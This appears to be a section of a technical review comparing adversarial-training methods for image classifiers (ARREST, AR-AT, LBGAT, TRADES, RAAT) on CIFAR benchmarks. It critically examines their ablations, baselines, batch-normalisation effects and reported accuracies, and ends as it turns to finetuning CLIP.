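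Compared with LBGAT, ARREST trades robustness for clean accuracy about one for one on both datasets. On CIFAR-100, it gains 2.8 points on clean images and loses 2.4 under attack. On CIFAR-10, its Sum is 0.04 higher, which is much smaller than the variation between training runs. Waseda and colleagues trained LBGAT five times in the same setting and got an average Sum of 140.75 with a standard deviation of 0.34. With ResNet-18, their LBGAT runs averaged 133.86, while ARREST's published figures add up to 132.77.

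The case for ARREST over LBGAT is stronger on CIFAR-100, where LBGAT's Sum averaged 95.09 over five runs (standard deviation 0.64), more than two points below ARREST's. Even this lead is uncertain, because Waseda and colleagues list a Sum of 96.79 for their reproduction of LBGAT in another table. ARREST's clearest advantage is that it keeps more clean accuracy.

Raising the replay threshold $\varphi$ lets representations drift further before replay starts, which increases robustness and lowers clean accuracy. Suzuki and colleagues used thresholds of 30°, 37.5° and 45° on CIFAR-10, and 30°, 32.5° and 35° on CIFAR-100. They plotted the results beside those of TRADES with penalty weights $\beta$ of 0.5, 1 and 6, and ARREST had higher clean accuracy at similar robustness. This is better evidence than any single pair of accuracies, because it does not depend on how each method balances clean accuracy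 and robustness at one setting. They did not vary LBGAT's balance between the two in the same way.

### What each component contributes

Suzuki and colleagues tested finetuning alone, then with each constraint separately, then with both. All robust accuracies are under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10.

| Training | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, robust | WideResNet, clean | WideResNet, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
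| Standard | 94.53% | 0% | 95.37% | 0% |
| Adversarial, from scratch | 84.71% | 44.19% | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Finetuning only | 84.08% | 45.36% | 87.54% | 48.74% |
| Finetuning + distance penalty | 85.11% | 46.01% | 88.52% | 50.20% |
| Finetuning + noisy replay | 85.52% | 45.29% | 88.94% | 48.63% |
| ARREST (both) | 86.63% | 46.14% | 90.24% | 50.20% |

On WideResNet, ARREST is 6.2 points more robust than adversarial training from scratch, and plain finetuning accounts for 4.7 of those points. Clean accuracy rises by 3.1 points, but 2.7 of them come from the two constraints and only 0.4 from plain finetuning. Starting from an accurate network is therefore not enough to keep its accuracy. On ResNet-18, plain finetuning is 0.6 points less accurate on clean images than adversarial training, and adding the constraints then raises clean accuracy by 2.5 points.

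On WideResNet, the distance penalty raises accuracy by 1.0 points on clean images and 1.5 points under attack. Noisy replay raises clean accuracy by 1.4 points and leaves robust accuracy almost unchanged (down 0.1). Adding replay to a network that already has the penalty raises clean accuracy by another 1.7 points and again leaves robustness unchanged. ResNet-18 shows the same pattern with smaller gains in robustness. The previous methods left open whether a constraint on hidden units would preserve features that an attacker can exploit, but on this benchmark the penalty makes networks more robust.

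Results are similar under most other attacks. Under the CW attack, for example, WideResNet's accuracy is 51.3% with finetuning only, 52.9% with the penalty, 51.4% with replay and 53.4% with both. One exception is ResNet-18 under 20-step PGD, where accuracy is 49.6% with the penalty alone and 49.4% with both constraints.

The replay-only networks used $\varphi=45°$, which Suzuki and colleagues found by trying angles from 15° to 75° in steps of 15°. They say that 30° works less well without the penalty. The similarity measurements discussed below may explain why. After plain finetuning, clean images have an average drift of 0.247, well above the 30° threshold of 0.134, so that threshold would probably switch most images to noise and leave few adversarial ones to learn from. The 45° threshold is 0.293, which is above the average drift. The search gave replay a fair chance, but Suzuki and colleagues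 mention no separate validation images, so the chosen angle may be slightly overfitted to the test set.

### How much depends on the baseline

ARREST improves robust accuracy over adversarial training by 2.0 points on ResNet-18 and 6.2 points on WideResNet. The larger gain may reflect a weak WideResNet baseline rather than a constraint on representations working better in larger networks. Larger networks are usually more robust, but adversarial training reaches 44.04% on WideResNet, slightly below its 44.19% on the much smaller ResNet-18.

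The WideResNet baseline is Mądry and colleagues' network, and Suzuki and colleagues took its accuracies from RobustBench. Waseda and colleagues later retrained the baseline with the original settings. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained it three times per setting and kept the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under ten-step PGD, which limits the damage from robust overfitting. Their large network was WideResNet-28-10, which has fewer layers than WideResNet-34-10. The last two columns give ARREST's published accuracy minus the baseline's.

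| Setting | Source of the baseline | Clean | AutoAttack | ARREST's clean lead | ARREST's robust lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Suzuki and colleagues | 84.71% | 44.19% | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Waseda and colleagues | 83.77% | 42.42% | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Wang and colleagues | 82.92% | 46.74% | 3.7 | −0.6 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | Suzuki and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% | 3.1 | 6.2 |
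| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | Waseda and colleagues | 86.06% | 46.26% | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | Wang and colleagues | 87.49% | 50.96% | 2.8 | −0.8 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | Suzuki and colleagues | 59.59% | 22.86% | 13.5 | 1.5 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | Waseda and colleagues | 59.83% | 23.94% | 13.2 | 0.4 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | Wang and colleagues | 59.95% | 27.27% | 13.1 | −3.0 |

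ARREST has higher clean accuracy than every baseline, by more than 13 points on CIFAR-100. Its gain in robustness depends on the baseline. Against the reruns by Waseda and colleagues, the gain is nearly the same for both networks, so the large gap between ResNet-18 and WideResNet may come mostly from an unusually weak WideResNet baseline. Against the checkpoints that Wang and colleagues selected, ARREST is slightly less robust on CIFAR-10 and clearly less robust on CIFAR-100.

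These results come from different teams and code, and in one case from networks of different depth, so differences of under a point mean little. Selecting the checkpoint with the highest attacked accuracy may also overstate the baseline's robustness. Still, stopping ordinary adversarial training at the right moment seems to improve robustness at least as much as plain finetuning does. The 4.7 points of robustness that plain finetuning gains in the ablation could therefore come from its short schedule, which leaves less time for robust overfitting, rather than from its starting weights. Compared with a well-run baseline, ARREST mainly improves clean accuracy, and on CIFAR-10 nearly all of that improvement comes from the two constraints.

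### Do preserved representations cause the accuracy?

Suzuki and colleagues argue that ARREST is accurate on clean images because it preserves the standard network's representations of them. To check that it preserves them, they measured the average cosine similarity between each CIFAR-10 network's representations of clean test images and the standard network's. The table lists their measurements alongside the WideResNet accuracies from the ablation.

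| Training | Cosine similarity | Corresponding angle | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, from scratch | 0.255 | 75° | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Finetuning only | 0.753 | 41° | 87.54% | 48.74% |
| Finetuning + noisy replay | 0.764 | 40° | 88.94% | 48.63% |
| Finetuning + distance penalty | 0.894 | 27° | 88.52% | 50.20% |
| ARREST | 0.901 | 26° | 90.24% | 50.20% |

This only partly supports the argument. ARREST has both the highest similarity and the highest clean accuracy, but the steps in between fit much less well. Going from adversarial training to finetuning raises similarity by 0.498 but clean accuracy by only 0.4 points, though much of that rise in similarity may reflect the shared starting weights. Adding noisy replay to finetuning raises similarity by only 0.011 but clean accuracy by 1.4 points. Adding the distance penalty instead raises similarity by 0.141 and clean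 accuracy by 1.0 points. The replay-only network is therefore more accurate on clean images than the penalty-only network, although its representations are much further from the reference.

Among the four finetuned networks, similarity tracks robust accuracy more closely than clean accuracy. The two networks with similarity near 0.76 have robust accuracy near 48.7%, and the two with similarity near 0.90 both have 50.20%. This is plausible because the penalty applies to perturbed images, which trains the network to keep its representation stable under attack. Four networks are too few to establish a general relation, but they do show that higher average similarity does not always bring higher clean accuracy.

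Average cosine similarity may also be too coarse a measure to rule out preservation as the explanation for the accuracy. A few of the 40,960 directions could carry most of the class information, and replay might restore those while barely changing the average. Replay also acts only on images with unusually high drift, and the average is a poor measure of drift in those images.

A simpler explanation for replay's effect is that the network spends part of its training on nearly clean images. Tsipras and colleagues found that including clean images in the batch raised clean accuracy without a reference model, but lowered robust accuracy. ARREST's ten final epochs, which use only adversarial images, may recover that loss. Replaying the same number of noised images, chosen at random, would test this explanation. If clean accuracy rose just as much, selecting images by drift would not matter. Suzuki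 and colleagues did not run this control.

They also plotted the representations of 2,000 clean test images in two dimensions and found the classes better separated in ARREST than in an adversarially trained network. This comparison adds little to the accuracy results, since a network that makes fewer errors will usually separate the classes better at the layer just before its classifier.

### Guidance by logits, attention maps and representations

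Suzuki and colleagues tested whether hidden activations are the right thing to match by replacing the distance penalty with two alternatives. One matched the reference model's logits, as LBGAT does, and the other matched its attention map, as AGKD-BML does. They used WideResNet-34-10 networks on CIFAR-10, kept adversarial finetuning the same, and left out replay.

| Guidance | Weight λ | Clean | AutoAttack |
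|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.54% | 48.74% |
| Logits | 1 | 87.45% | 49.62% |
| Attention map | 2 | 87.70% | 49.05% |
| Representation | 50 | 88.52% | 50.20% |

Matching representations worked best for both robust and clean accuracy. Matching logits raised robust accuracy by 0.9 points but didn't improve clean accuracy, and matching attention maps had little effect on either. Suzuki and colleagues suggest that reducing the representation to logits or an attention map weakens the penalty.

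But the weights in the table could also explain the weakness. Suzuki and colleagues took the weights of 1 and 2 from the papers that introduced LBGAT and AGKD-BML, which trained networks from random initialisation with different losses. They write all three penalties with the same distance function $d$ and describe no other change in settings. If they used the angular distance throughout, a 30° difference would add a penalty of 0.13 for logits, 0.27 for attention maps and 6.7 for representations. The two alternatives would then be very weak penalties regardless of what they matched. A fair test would tune the weight separately for each type of guidance.

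These results also do not show that matching representations is better than LBGAT. LBGAT outperforms finetuning with logit guidance on both measures. It is 0.3 points less accurate on clean images than finetuning with the distance penalty alone, but 2.0 points more robust. ARREST needs noisy replay to match LBGAT on the Sum.

The choice of distance function made little difference. Finetuning under the penalty reached 88.52% clean and 50.20% robust accuracy with the angular distance, 88.34% and 50.06% with the mean squared error, and 88.31% and 50.13% with the mean absolute error. These gaps are within sampling error, so they are too small to show which distance is best. Only the angular distance leaves the overall size of the activations unconstrained, and the similar results suggest that this brings no great benefit. They also suggest that having some penalty on the hidden layer matters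 more than its exact form.

### Replication and a rival explanation

No independent team appears to have rerun ARREST. Its conference page has the paper and a supplement but no link to code. Waseda and colleagues reran adversarial training, TRADES and LBGAT for their comparison, but copied ARREST's results from the paper because they found no official implementation. Wang and colleagues (2026) leave ARREST out of their main comparisons. Suzuki and colleagues report one pair of accuracies per setting, with no spread over repeated runs. The missing spread matters little for the 13-point gain on CIFAR-100, but more for the ablation, where several steps change accuracy by about one point.

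Waseda and colleagues also propose a different explanation of why guidance from a second network helps. In ARREST and LBGAT, one network processes the clean images that serve as targets, and another processes the adversarial images. A single network could learn to make its clean and adversarial representations agree by making the clean ones worse. Separate networks also have separate batch normalisation layers, so the statistics of clean and adversarial images do not mix. In experiments with their own losses, versions without measures against these two problems became more robust when they used separate networks for clean and adversarial images.

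Waseda and colleagues did not test this explanation on ARREST. The point about targets fits ARREST well because its reference model is frozen and cannot get worse. It fits LBGAT less well because LBGAT's standard network keeps learning and the matching loss also changes it. The point about normalisation is harder to reconcile with noisy replay, which puts noised and adversarial images into the same batch. If mixed statistics did serious harm, replay should have lowered robust accuracy substantially, but on WideResNet the drop was 0.1 points without the distance penalty, and there was no drop with the penalty.

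## AR-AT: matching clean and adversarial representations within one network

ARREST uses a network that has already had standard training as both its starting point and its frozen reference. AR-AT (asymmetric representation-regularised adversarial training), which Waseda and colleagues presented at ICLR 2025, instead trains one network from random weights. The network's own representation of a clean image is the target for its representation of the adversarial version. If AR-AT does as well as ARREST, a representation constraint does not need a pretrained reference model.

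### Moving one representation or both

Waseda and colleagues start from a simple loss and repair it step by step. For a clean image $x$ and its adversarial version $x'$, with latent representations $z$ and $z'$, the simple loss is

$$L_{\text{naive}}=\alpha\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x'),y\big)+\beta\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),y\big)+\gamma\,d(z',z),$$

where $d$ is the cosine distance. The first two terms teach the network to classify both images, and the third penalises any difference between their representations.

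The penalty can shrink in two ways: $z'$ can move towards $z$, or $z$ can move towards $z'$. A stop-gradient, written $\mathrm{sg}$, treats a quantity as a constant when the trainer computes gradients. With it, the gradient of the penalty splits into two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta\, d(z',z)=\nabla_\theta\, d\big(z',\mathrm{sg}(z)\big)+\nabla_\theta\, d\big(\mathrm{sg}(z'),z\big).$$

The first part moves the adversarial representation towards the clean one, which removes the effect of the attack. The second moves the clean representation towards one that the attack has damaged. Waseda and colleagues suspected that the second part makes classification harder to learn.

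They tested this by looking for gradient conflict. Two losses conflict when the dot product of their gradients is negative, because a small gradient step on one loss then raises the other. Suppose a model has two weights, $w=(1,2)$, and scores the correct class as $w\cdot x$. The clean input is $x=(3,0)$ and the attacker changes it to $x'=(3,-1)$, so the scores are 3 and 1. Let the classification loss be minus the sum of the two scores, and let the penalty be half the squared gap between them. The last two columns of the table give the scores after one gradient step of size 0.01.

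| Loss | Gradient | Dot product with classification gradient | Clean score | Adversarial score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | (−6, 1) | 37 | 3.18 | 1.19 |
| Penalty, moving $z'$ only | (−6, 2) | 38 | 3.18 | 1.20 |
| Penalty, moving $z$ only | (6, 0) | −36 | 2.82 | 0.82 |
| Full penalty | (0, 2) | 2 | 3.00 | 1.02 |

Moving the clean score lowers both scores and leaves the gap at 2, so in this example it only does harm. If this part had the same weight as the classification loss, it would cancel nearly all the progress on classification. Moving the adversarial score raises both scores and narrows the gap slightly. The clean score changes even though the penalty treats it as a constant, because the same weights produce both scores. A stop-gradient therefore removes only the part of the update that aims to bring the clean representation closer to the adversarial one, and the clean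 representation can still move.

Measurements in real networks follow the same pattern. Waseda and colleagues compared the gradient of the two classification terms with the gradient of the penalty throughout training. The part of the penalty gradient that moves the clean representation conflicted strongly with the classification gradient. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the average cosine similarity between the classification and penalty gradients was 0.06 with the full penalty and 0.68 with the stop-gradient.

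They say the full penalty itself conflicts with classification, because the two had opposing gradients on over 40% of the network's parameters, and on about half in a later test with different batch sizes. But two unrelated gradients would also have opposite signs on about half of the parameters and a similarity near zero. The figures therefore suggest a weaker conclusion, that the full penalty gives classification little help. Some conflict is also unavoidable when training balances two aims. At a minimum of the total loss, the weighted gradients of its two parts must cancel, so they point in opposite directions unless both are zero.

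Other work addresses such conflicts differently. *ExGrad* (2026), for example, measures how each candidate update changes the network's margin on adversarial images and combines the updates accordingly, instead of using the angles between gradients.

AR-AT next adds a predictor $h$, a small network of two linear layers that takes $z'$ as input. The penalty becomes $d\big(h(z'),\mathrm{sg}(z)\big)$, so the adversarial representation only has to contain enough information for $h$ to reconstruct the clean one. The adversarial image changes every time PGD runs, and Waseda and colleagues expect the predictor to absorb some of that variation before it disturbs the classifier. With the predictor, adversarial representations changed less from epoch to epoch, and the gradients were smaller. The predictor is unnecessary after training.

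### Separate batch normalisation

AR-AT also changes the network's batch normalisation layers, which rescale each activation $v$ to

$$\hat v=a\,\frac{v-\mu}{\sigma}+b .$$

During training, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of that activation over the current batch. The layer also keeps running averages of them for use at test time. The scale $a$ and shift $b$ are learned weights.

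Suppose an activation averages 2 on clean images and 4 on adversarial ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. A batch with equal numbers of both has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. Normalising with these values, before the scale and shift, moves the clean average to −0.71 and the adversarial average to 0.71. If each kind of image has its own normalisation layer, both averages become 0, and later layers receive both kinds on the same scale.

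Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, found that sharing normalisation layers between clean and adversarial images can greatly reduce robust accuracy. They trained a large ImageNet network with a perturbation budget of 16/255 and tested it with 2,000 steps of PGD aimed at random wrong classes. Training on adversarial images alone gave 39.2% robust accuracy. Adding an equal number of clean images lowered it to 20.9%, and giving the clean images their own normalisation layers brought it back to 38.3%. They attributed the drop to the mismatch between the clean and adversarial distributions, arguing that a shared layer cannot estimate the statistics of the mixture well.

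A later experiment casts doubt on that explanation. In *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) separated the statistics ($\mu$ and $\sigma$) from the learned weights ($a$ and $b$). They trained ResNet-18 on clean and adversarial CIFAR-10 images and tested it with AutoAttack at the perturbation budget used in training. Where a network had two sets of statistics or weights, the table uses the adversarial set.

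| What clean and adversarial images have separately | Robust, 8/255 | Robust, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.03% | 0.48% |
| Statistics only | 42.96% | 10.64% |
| Scale and shift only | 44.63% | 23.43% |
| Both | 46.19% | 23.14% |

At the larger budget, separating the learned scale and shift restores all the robustness, while separating the statistics restores less than half. Zhang and colleagues also found that clean and adversarial images produce nearly the same statistics when they pass through layers with the same scale and shift. In a standard network, adversarial perturbations of 16/255 shifted the statistics about as much as random noise of the same size. They therefore think the network is learning two tasks, accuracy and robustness, and needs some separate weights for each. These results also weaken the distribution-mismatch hypothesis that ARREST relies on, at least for mismatch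 in normalisation statistics.

The fully shared network had 49.75% robust accuracy under ten-step PGD at 8/255, so PGD revealed almost none of the failure. That may be why Xie and Yuille, who tested with PGD, thought shared layers were safe at that budget.

AR-AT separates both the statistics and the learned weights of its normalisation layers, so its results cannot show which separation matters more. During training, adversarial images use the main normalisation layers and clean images use an auxiliary set, while both share the convolutional layers. After training, AR-AT discards the auxiliary set and uses the main layers for every image. AdvProp, by Xie and colleagues, keeps the clean layers instead. *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022) describes a third arrangement, with clean layers for clean test images and adversarial layers for adversarial ones. This arrangement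 requires the defender to know which images an attacker has altered.

For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, AR-AT's main layers give 87.93% clean accuracy and 52.13% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD. With the auxiliary layers, the same convolutional weights give 92.84% and 1.98%. The clean representations that AR-AT tries to match therefore come from an accurate classifier with almost no robustness. In this respect the clean branch is much like ARREST's reference model, although it learns during training and shares most of its weights with the robust network.

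### What each part contributes

Waseda and colleagues left out the predictor and applied the penalty only to the last hidden layer, to isolate the effects of the stop-gradient and the separate normalisation. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Version | CIFAR-10, WideResNet | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, WideResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive loss | 86.25% / 41.17% | 82.93% / 46.50% | 61.70% / 20.72% |
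| Stop-gradient | 86.60% / 42.04% | 82.47% / 45.21% | 61.82% / 19.76% |
| Separate normalisation | 87.13% / 47.31% | 84.35% / 47.96% | 62.72% / 24.32% |
| Both | 88.27% / 47.98% | 85.51% / 49.30% | 67.87% / 24.46% |

Removing the gradient conflict improves accuracy little by itself, and gradient similarity predicts accuracy poorly. With WideResNet on CIFAR-10, the stop-gradient raises gradient similarity from 0.03 to 0.31, but clean accuracy rises by only 0.4 points and robust accuracy by 0.9. Separate normalisation raises robust accuracy by 6.1 points in the same setting, while gradient similarity stays near zero (0.01). On ResNet-18, the stop-gradient produces the highest similarity of the four versions and the lowest clean and robust accuracy.

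The stop-gradient is more useful once the normalisation layers are separate. On CIFAR-100, it then adds 5.2 points of clean accuracy and hardly changes robustness. Waseda and colleagues explain that the stop-gradient also weakens the penalty, so clean and adversarial representations drift further apart and a shared normalisation layer suits them less well. The distance between the representations did grow faster with the stop-gradient, but it also grew during standard training and ordinary adversarial training, where no mixing occurs, so growth alone is not a sign of the problem.

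The gain may also have occurred because the full penalty was too strong. Waseda and colleagues varied the penalty weight only for the complete method, so a weaker symmetric penalty might have produced some of the same gain.

The predictor has a less certain effect. On ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, adding it to the last version in the table raised clean accuracy from 85.51% to 87.23% and left AutoAttack accuracy at 49.30%. In a second ablation, what appears to be the same combination, predictor included, has a clean accuracy of 86.29%, so the gain could be from about 0.8 to 1.7 points. On CIFAR-100, the gain was 0.6 points.

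The complete method has two more parts. One sets the weights of the classification terms automatically, from the clean accuracy $A_{t-1}$ that the clean branch reached on the training images in the previous epoch:

$$\alpha_t=A_{t-1},\qquad \beta_t=1-A_{t-1}.$$

When clean accuracy is 40%, the adversarial term has a weight of 0.4 and the clean term 0.6. At 90%, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, so training shifts towards adversarial images as the network classifies clean ones more accurately. On WideResNet, this gave 90.81% clean accuracy and 52.72% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 91.39% and 49.17% when both weights were set to 1. On ResNet-18, automatic weights did about as well as the best fixed ones.

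The other part applies the penalty at every activation layer in the network's last stage, with a separate predictor for each. On WideResNet, using all these layers instead of just the penultimate layer raised clean accuracy from 88.87% to 90.81%, but PGD accuracy by only 0.2 points. Also including the previous stage lowered WideResNet's robust accuracy. Waseda and colleagues conclude that the exact choice of layers is not critical as long as they are late in the network.

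### The complete method and ARREST

AR-AT's results are averages over five runs, while ARREST's are the single published figures. Each cell again gives clean accuracy and then AutoAttack accuracy.

| Setting | ARREST | AR-AT | AR-AT with weight averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 86.63% / 46.14% | 87.82% / 49.02% | 86.44% / 50.28% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 90.24% / 50.20% | 90.89% / 50.77% | 90.06% / 54.03% |
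| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 73.05% / 24.32% | 72.51% / 24.18% | 72.37% / 27.31% |

Without weight averaging, AR-AT on WideResNet is slightly ahead of ARREST on CIFAR-10 and slightly behind on CIFAR-100, by margins close to AR-AT's own variation between runs. On ResNet-18, AR-AT is clearly more robust. A pretrained reference model is therefore not necessary to match ARREST's clean accuracy on these benchmarks.

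Weight averaging replaces the final weights with an average of the weights from several points in training. With WideResNet on CIFAR-10, it raises robust accuracy by 3.3 points and lowers clean accuracy by 0.8 points. Waseda and colleagues applied it only to AR-AT, and ARREST might also have benefited from it, so the last column does not show that AR-AT is better than ARREST.

Pretraining saves computation when adversarial finetuning is short. AR-AT takes about 15% more time per batch than ordinary adversarial training, while TRADES and LBGAT each take about 50% more. But AR-AT runs for 100 epochs with ten PGD steps per image, which is roughly equivalent to 1,270 epochs of standard training. ARREST takes the equivalent of about 330 epochs, including its clean pretraining.

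AR-AT's balance between clean and robust accuracy can also be adjusted. With a training budget of 9/255 instead of 8/255, and the same tests as before, WideResNet had 89.83% clean accuracy and 52.60% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. LBGAT had 88.28% and 52.49%, so AR-AT's gain is mainly in clean accuracy. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet with larger images than CIFAR's, AR-AT had 88.66% clean and 59.28% robust accuracy, compared with 84.58% and 52.25% for adversarial training.

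### Invariance is not enough

A network whose representations never changed under attack would classify each clean image and its adversarial version the same way, though possibly incorrectly. Waseda and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between clean and adversarial representations at the penultimate layer of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Their comparison includes MART, a variant of TRADES that gives more weight to images that are difficult for the network. The accuracies for the naive loss come from the ablation.

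| Method | Cosine similarity | Angle | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive loss | 0.9985 | 3° | 82.93% | 46.50% |
| TRADES | 0.9693 | 14° | 81.25% | 48.54% |
| AR-AT | 0.9450 | 19° | 87.82% | 49.02% |
| Adversarial training | 0.9423 | 20° | 83.77% | 42.42% |
| MART | 0.9390 | 20° | 82.15% | 47.83% |
| LBGAT | 0.9236 | 23° | 85.00% | 48.85% |

The naive loss produces by far the most stable representations, but its clean accuracy is lower than that of ordinary adversarial training. LBGAT has the least stable representations and the second-highest accuracy both on clean images and under attack. AR-AT's representations are about as stable as those of adversarial training, but AR-AT is 4 points more accurate on clean images and 6.6 points more accurate under attack.

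A network can lower a cosine penalty by making all its representations point in similar directions, including those of images from different classes. In a plot of clean representations, the naive network's classes are less distinct than AR-AT's. Waseda and colleagues do not report the similarity between two unrelated images, which would be a useful baseline because 0.9985 means little if a cat and a truck already have a similarity of 0.99.

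### Why a separate network helps

Waseda and colleagues think LBGAT and ARREST work because a separate network avoids the same two problems, gradient conflict and shared normalisation.

To test this, they gave the clean and adversarial branches shared weights up to a chosen depth and separate weights beyond it, ranging from two complete networks to a single shared one. Training with the naive loss, or with AR-AT without separate normalisation, had difficulty producing robustness when the branches shared all their weights, and worked better with separate networks. Complete AR-AT did not need separate networks and improved when the branches shared layers.

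This supports the explanation, particularly the part about normalisation. The second version already had the stop-gradient, so a conflict in the penalty cannot be the only reason it performed poorly with shared weights. But separate networks also give the clean branch its own convolutional weights, which would help if accuracy and robustness were competing tasks, as Zhang and colleagues propose. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

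In a second test, Waseda and colleagues made an asymmetric version of TRADES by replacing AR-AT's penalty on representations with the TRADES output penalty. They kept the stop-gradient and separate normalisation, left out the predictor, and trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Method | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 81.25% | 48.54% |
| Asymmetric TRADES | 85.62% | 48.58% |
| Asymmetric TRADES without stop-gradient | 82.13% | 48.97% |
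| Asymmetric TRADES without separate normalisation | 80.90% | 49.93% |
| LBGAT | 85.50% | 49.26% |

Asymmetric TRADES uses one network and does about as well as LBGAT, which uses two. Much of the benefit of a second network is therefore available without one, although similar accuracy does not prove that LBGAT works for the same reasons. Removing either component of Asymmetric TRADES eliminates most of its gain in clean accuracy but slightly raises robust accuracy. In AR-AT on the same network and dataset, the components improve both clean and robust accuracy.

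These results also bear on whether matching representations is better than matching outputs. Waseda and colleagues point out that AR-AT has 2.2 points more clean accuracy and 0.4 points more robust accuracy than asymmetric TRADES. But the full method also uses predictors and penalises several layers. With one layer and no predictor, it reached 85.51% clean and 49.30% robust accuracy, almost the same as asymmetric TRADES. The advantage may therefore come from the extra layers and predictors, which are natural additions for hidden representations, rather than from matching the last hidden layer instead of the outputs.

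### Networks without batch normalisation

Transformers usually use layer normalisation, which computes its statistics from each image separately. Waseda and colleagues acknowledge that AR-AT may not apply directly to transformers, and leave open whether separate layer normalisation would work.

Computing normalisation statistics separately for each image may remove part of the problem, since clean and adversarial images then cannot affect each other's mean or variance. Xie and Yuille tested this on a convolutional network with group normalisation, which also works on one image at a time. Trained on equal numbers of clean and adversarial ImageNet images, it had 67.5% clean accuracy and 39.0% robust accuracy. The network with separate batch normalisation layers had 64.4% and 38.3%.

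If Zhang and colleagues are right about the learned scale and shift, though, separate layers could still help a transformer, because layer normalisation usually learns a scale and shift too. They also found that adding a TRADES-like output penalty raised the robust accuracy of a network with fully shared batch normalisation from 0.48% to 23.60% at 16/255, so a penalty may provide some of the benefit of separate layers. None of these experiments tests AR-AT's combination of parts on a transformer.

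### Robust Alignment: letting representations change

AR-AT tries to keep representations stable under attack. *Robust Alignment* (Wang et al., April 2026) argues instead that a representation should change with the perturbation, as long as the predicted label stays the same. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) presented an earlier method that likewise encouraged smooth changes.

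Wang and colleagues began with images near a decision boundary, which they defined as images that the network classifies correctly when clean but misclassifies under an attack of only 0.8/255. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and varied the attack on those images alone. Reducing the budget from 8/255 to 0.8/255, or to zero, had almost no effect on the final robust accuracy, and a small perturbation improved clean accuracy. Weakening the attack on the other images greatly reduced robustness. The result may be less surprising than they suggest, since a network that fails on an image at a tenth of the budget is far from robust on it at the full budget.

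They interpret the finding as a mismatch between changes in the input and changes in the representation. Their ideal, which they call robust alignment, requires the change at every hidden layer to be proportional to the change in the image. If $\Delta=x'-x$ and $h_\xi$ is the representation at layer $\xi$, then for every $\mu$ between 0 and 1,

$$h_\xi(x+\mu\Delta)-h_\xi(x)=\mu\,\big(h_\xi(x')-h_\xi(x)\big).$$

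Applying half the perturbation, for example, should move the representation half as far. This requirement conflicts with AR-AT less than it first appears to, because a representation that never changes also satisfies the equation, with both sides equal to zero.

The training method, RAAT, approximates this ideal in two ways.

1. It attacks boundary images with a tenth of the usual budget and other correctly classified images with the full budget.
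2. It makes two randomly cropped or flipped copies of each image, $\dot x$ and $\ddot x$, attacks both to get $\dot x'$ and $\ddot x'$, and blends the results. A penalty brings the prediction on the blended image closer to the same blend of the predictions on the clean copies:

$$p\big(\lambda\dot x'+(1-\lambda)\ddot x'\big)\;\approx\;\lambda\,p(\dot x)+(1-\lambda)\,p(\ddot x).$$

If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on one clean copy and 0.7 on the other, and $\lambda=0.25$, the target for the blended adversarial image is $0.25\times0.9+0.75\times0.7=0.75$. When $\lambda=1$, the penalty compares the outputs for an adversarial image and its clean version, much as TRADES does. RAAT therefore regularises outputs, although its motivation concerns hidden layers. Wang and colleagues prove that the penalty discourages curvature in the network's response to small changes,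 but only as the perturbation budget approaches zero.

Three of the four baselines below also appeared in the comparison with ARREST, and Wang and colleagues trained RAAT with the same networks and the same rule for choosing checkpoints.

| Setting | Adversarial training, clean / AutoAttack | RAAT, clean / AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 82.92% / 46.74% | 83.69% / 47.94% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 87.49% / 50.96% | 87.54% / 51.76% |
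| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 56.56% / 25.02% | 58.53% / 25.65% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 59.95% / 27.27% | 59.89% / 27.81% |

RAAT improves robust accuracy in all four settings, by 0.5 to 1.2 points, and clean accuracy in three. Much of the gain may come from encouraging consistent predictions across copies of an image. Cons-AT, an earlier method that also does this, reached 83.42% clean and 47.72% robust accuracy with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, within about 0.3 points of RAAT on both.

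Wang and colleagues also report that RAAT has the best average of clean and robust accuracy, 42.09%, among ten methods on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, but they did not test AR-AT or LBGAT. Using the same architecture and dataset, Waseda and colleagues report 67.51% clean and 23.38% robust accuracy for AR-AT, an average of 45.4%. AR-AT's clean accuracy is 9 points higher than RAAT's, and its robust accuracy is 2.3 points lower. The two teams used different training schedules and checkpoint selection methods, which could explain some of the difference in robustness but probably not the 9-point gap in clean accuracy.

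## Finetuning CLIP with labels under guidance from the original model

In the CIFAR experiments, networks are trained and tested on the same classes. CLIP's users choose their own classes, so a finetuned CLIP has to keep its accuracy and resist adversarial attacks even on datasets not used for finetuning. Researchers usually finetune the image encoder on one labelled dataset with the text encoder frozen, then test the model on a dozen or more other datasets.

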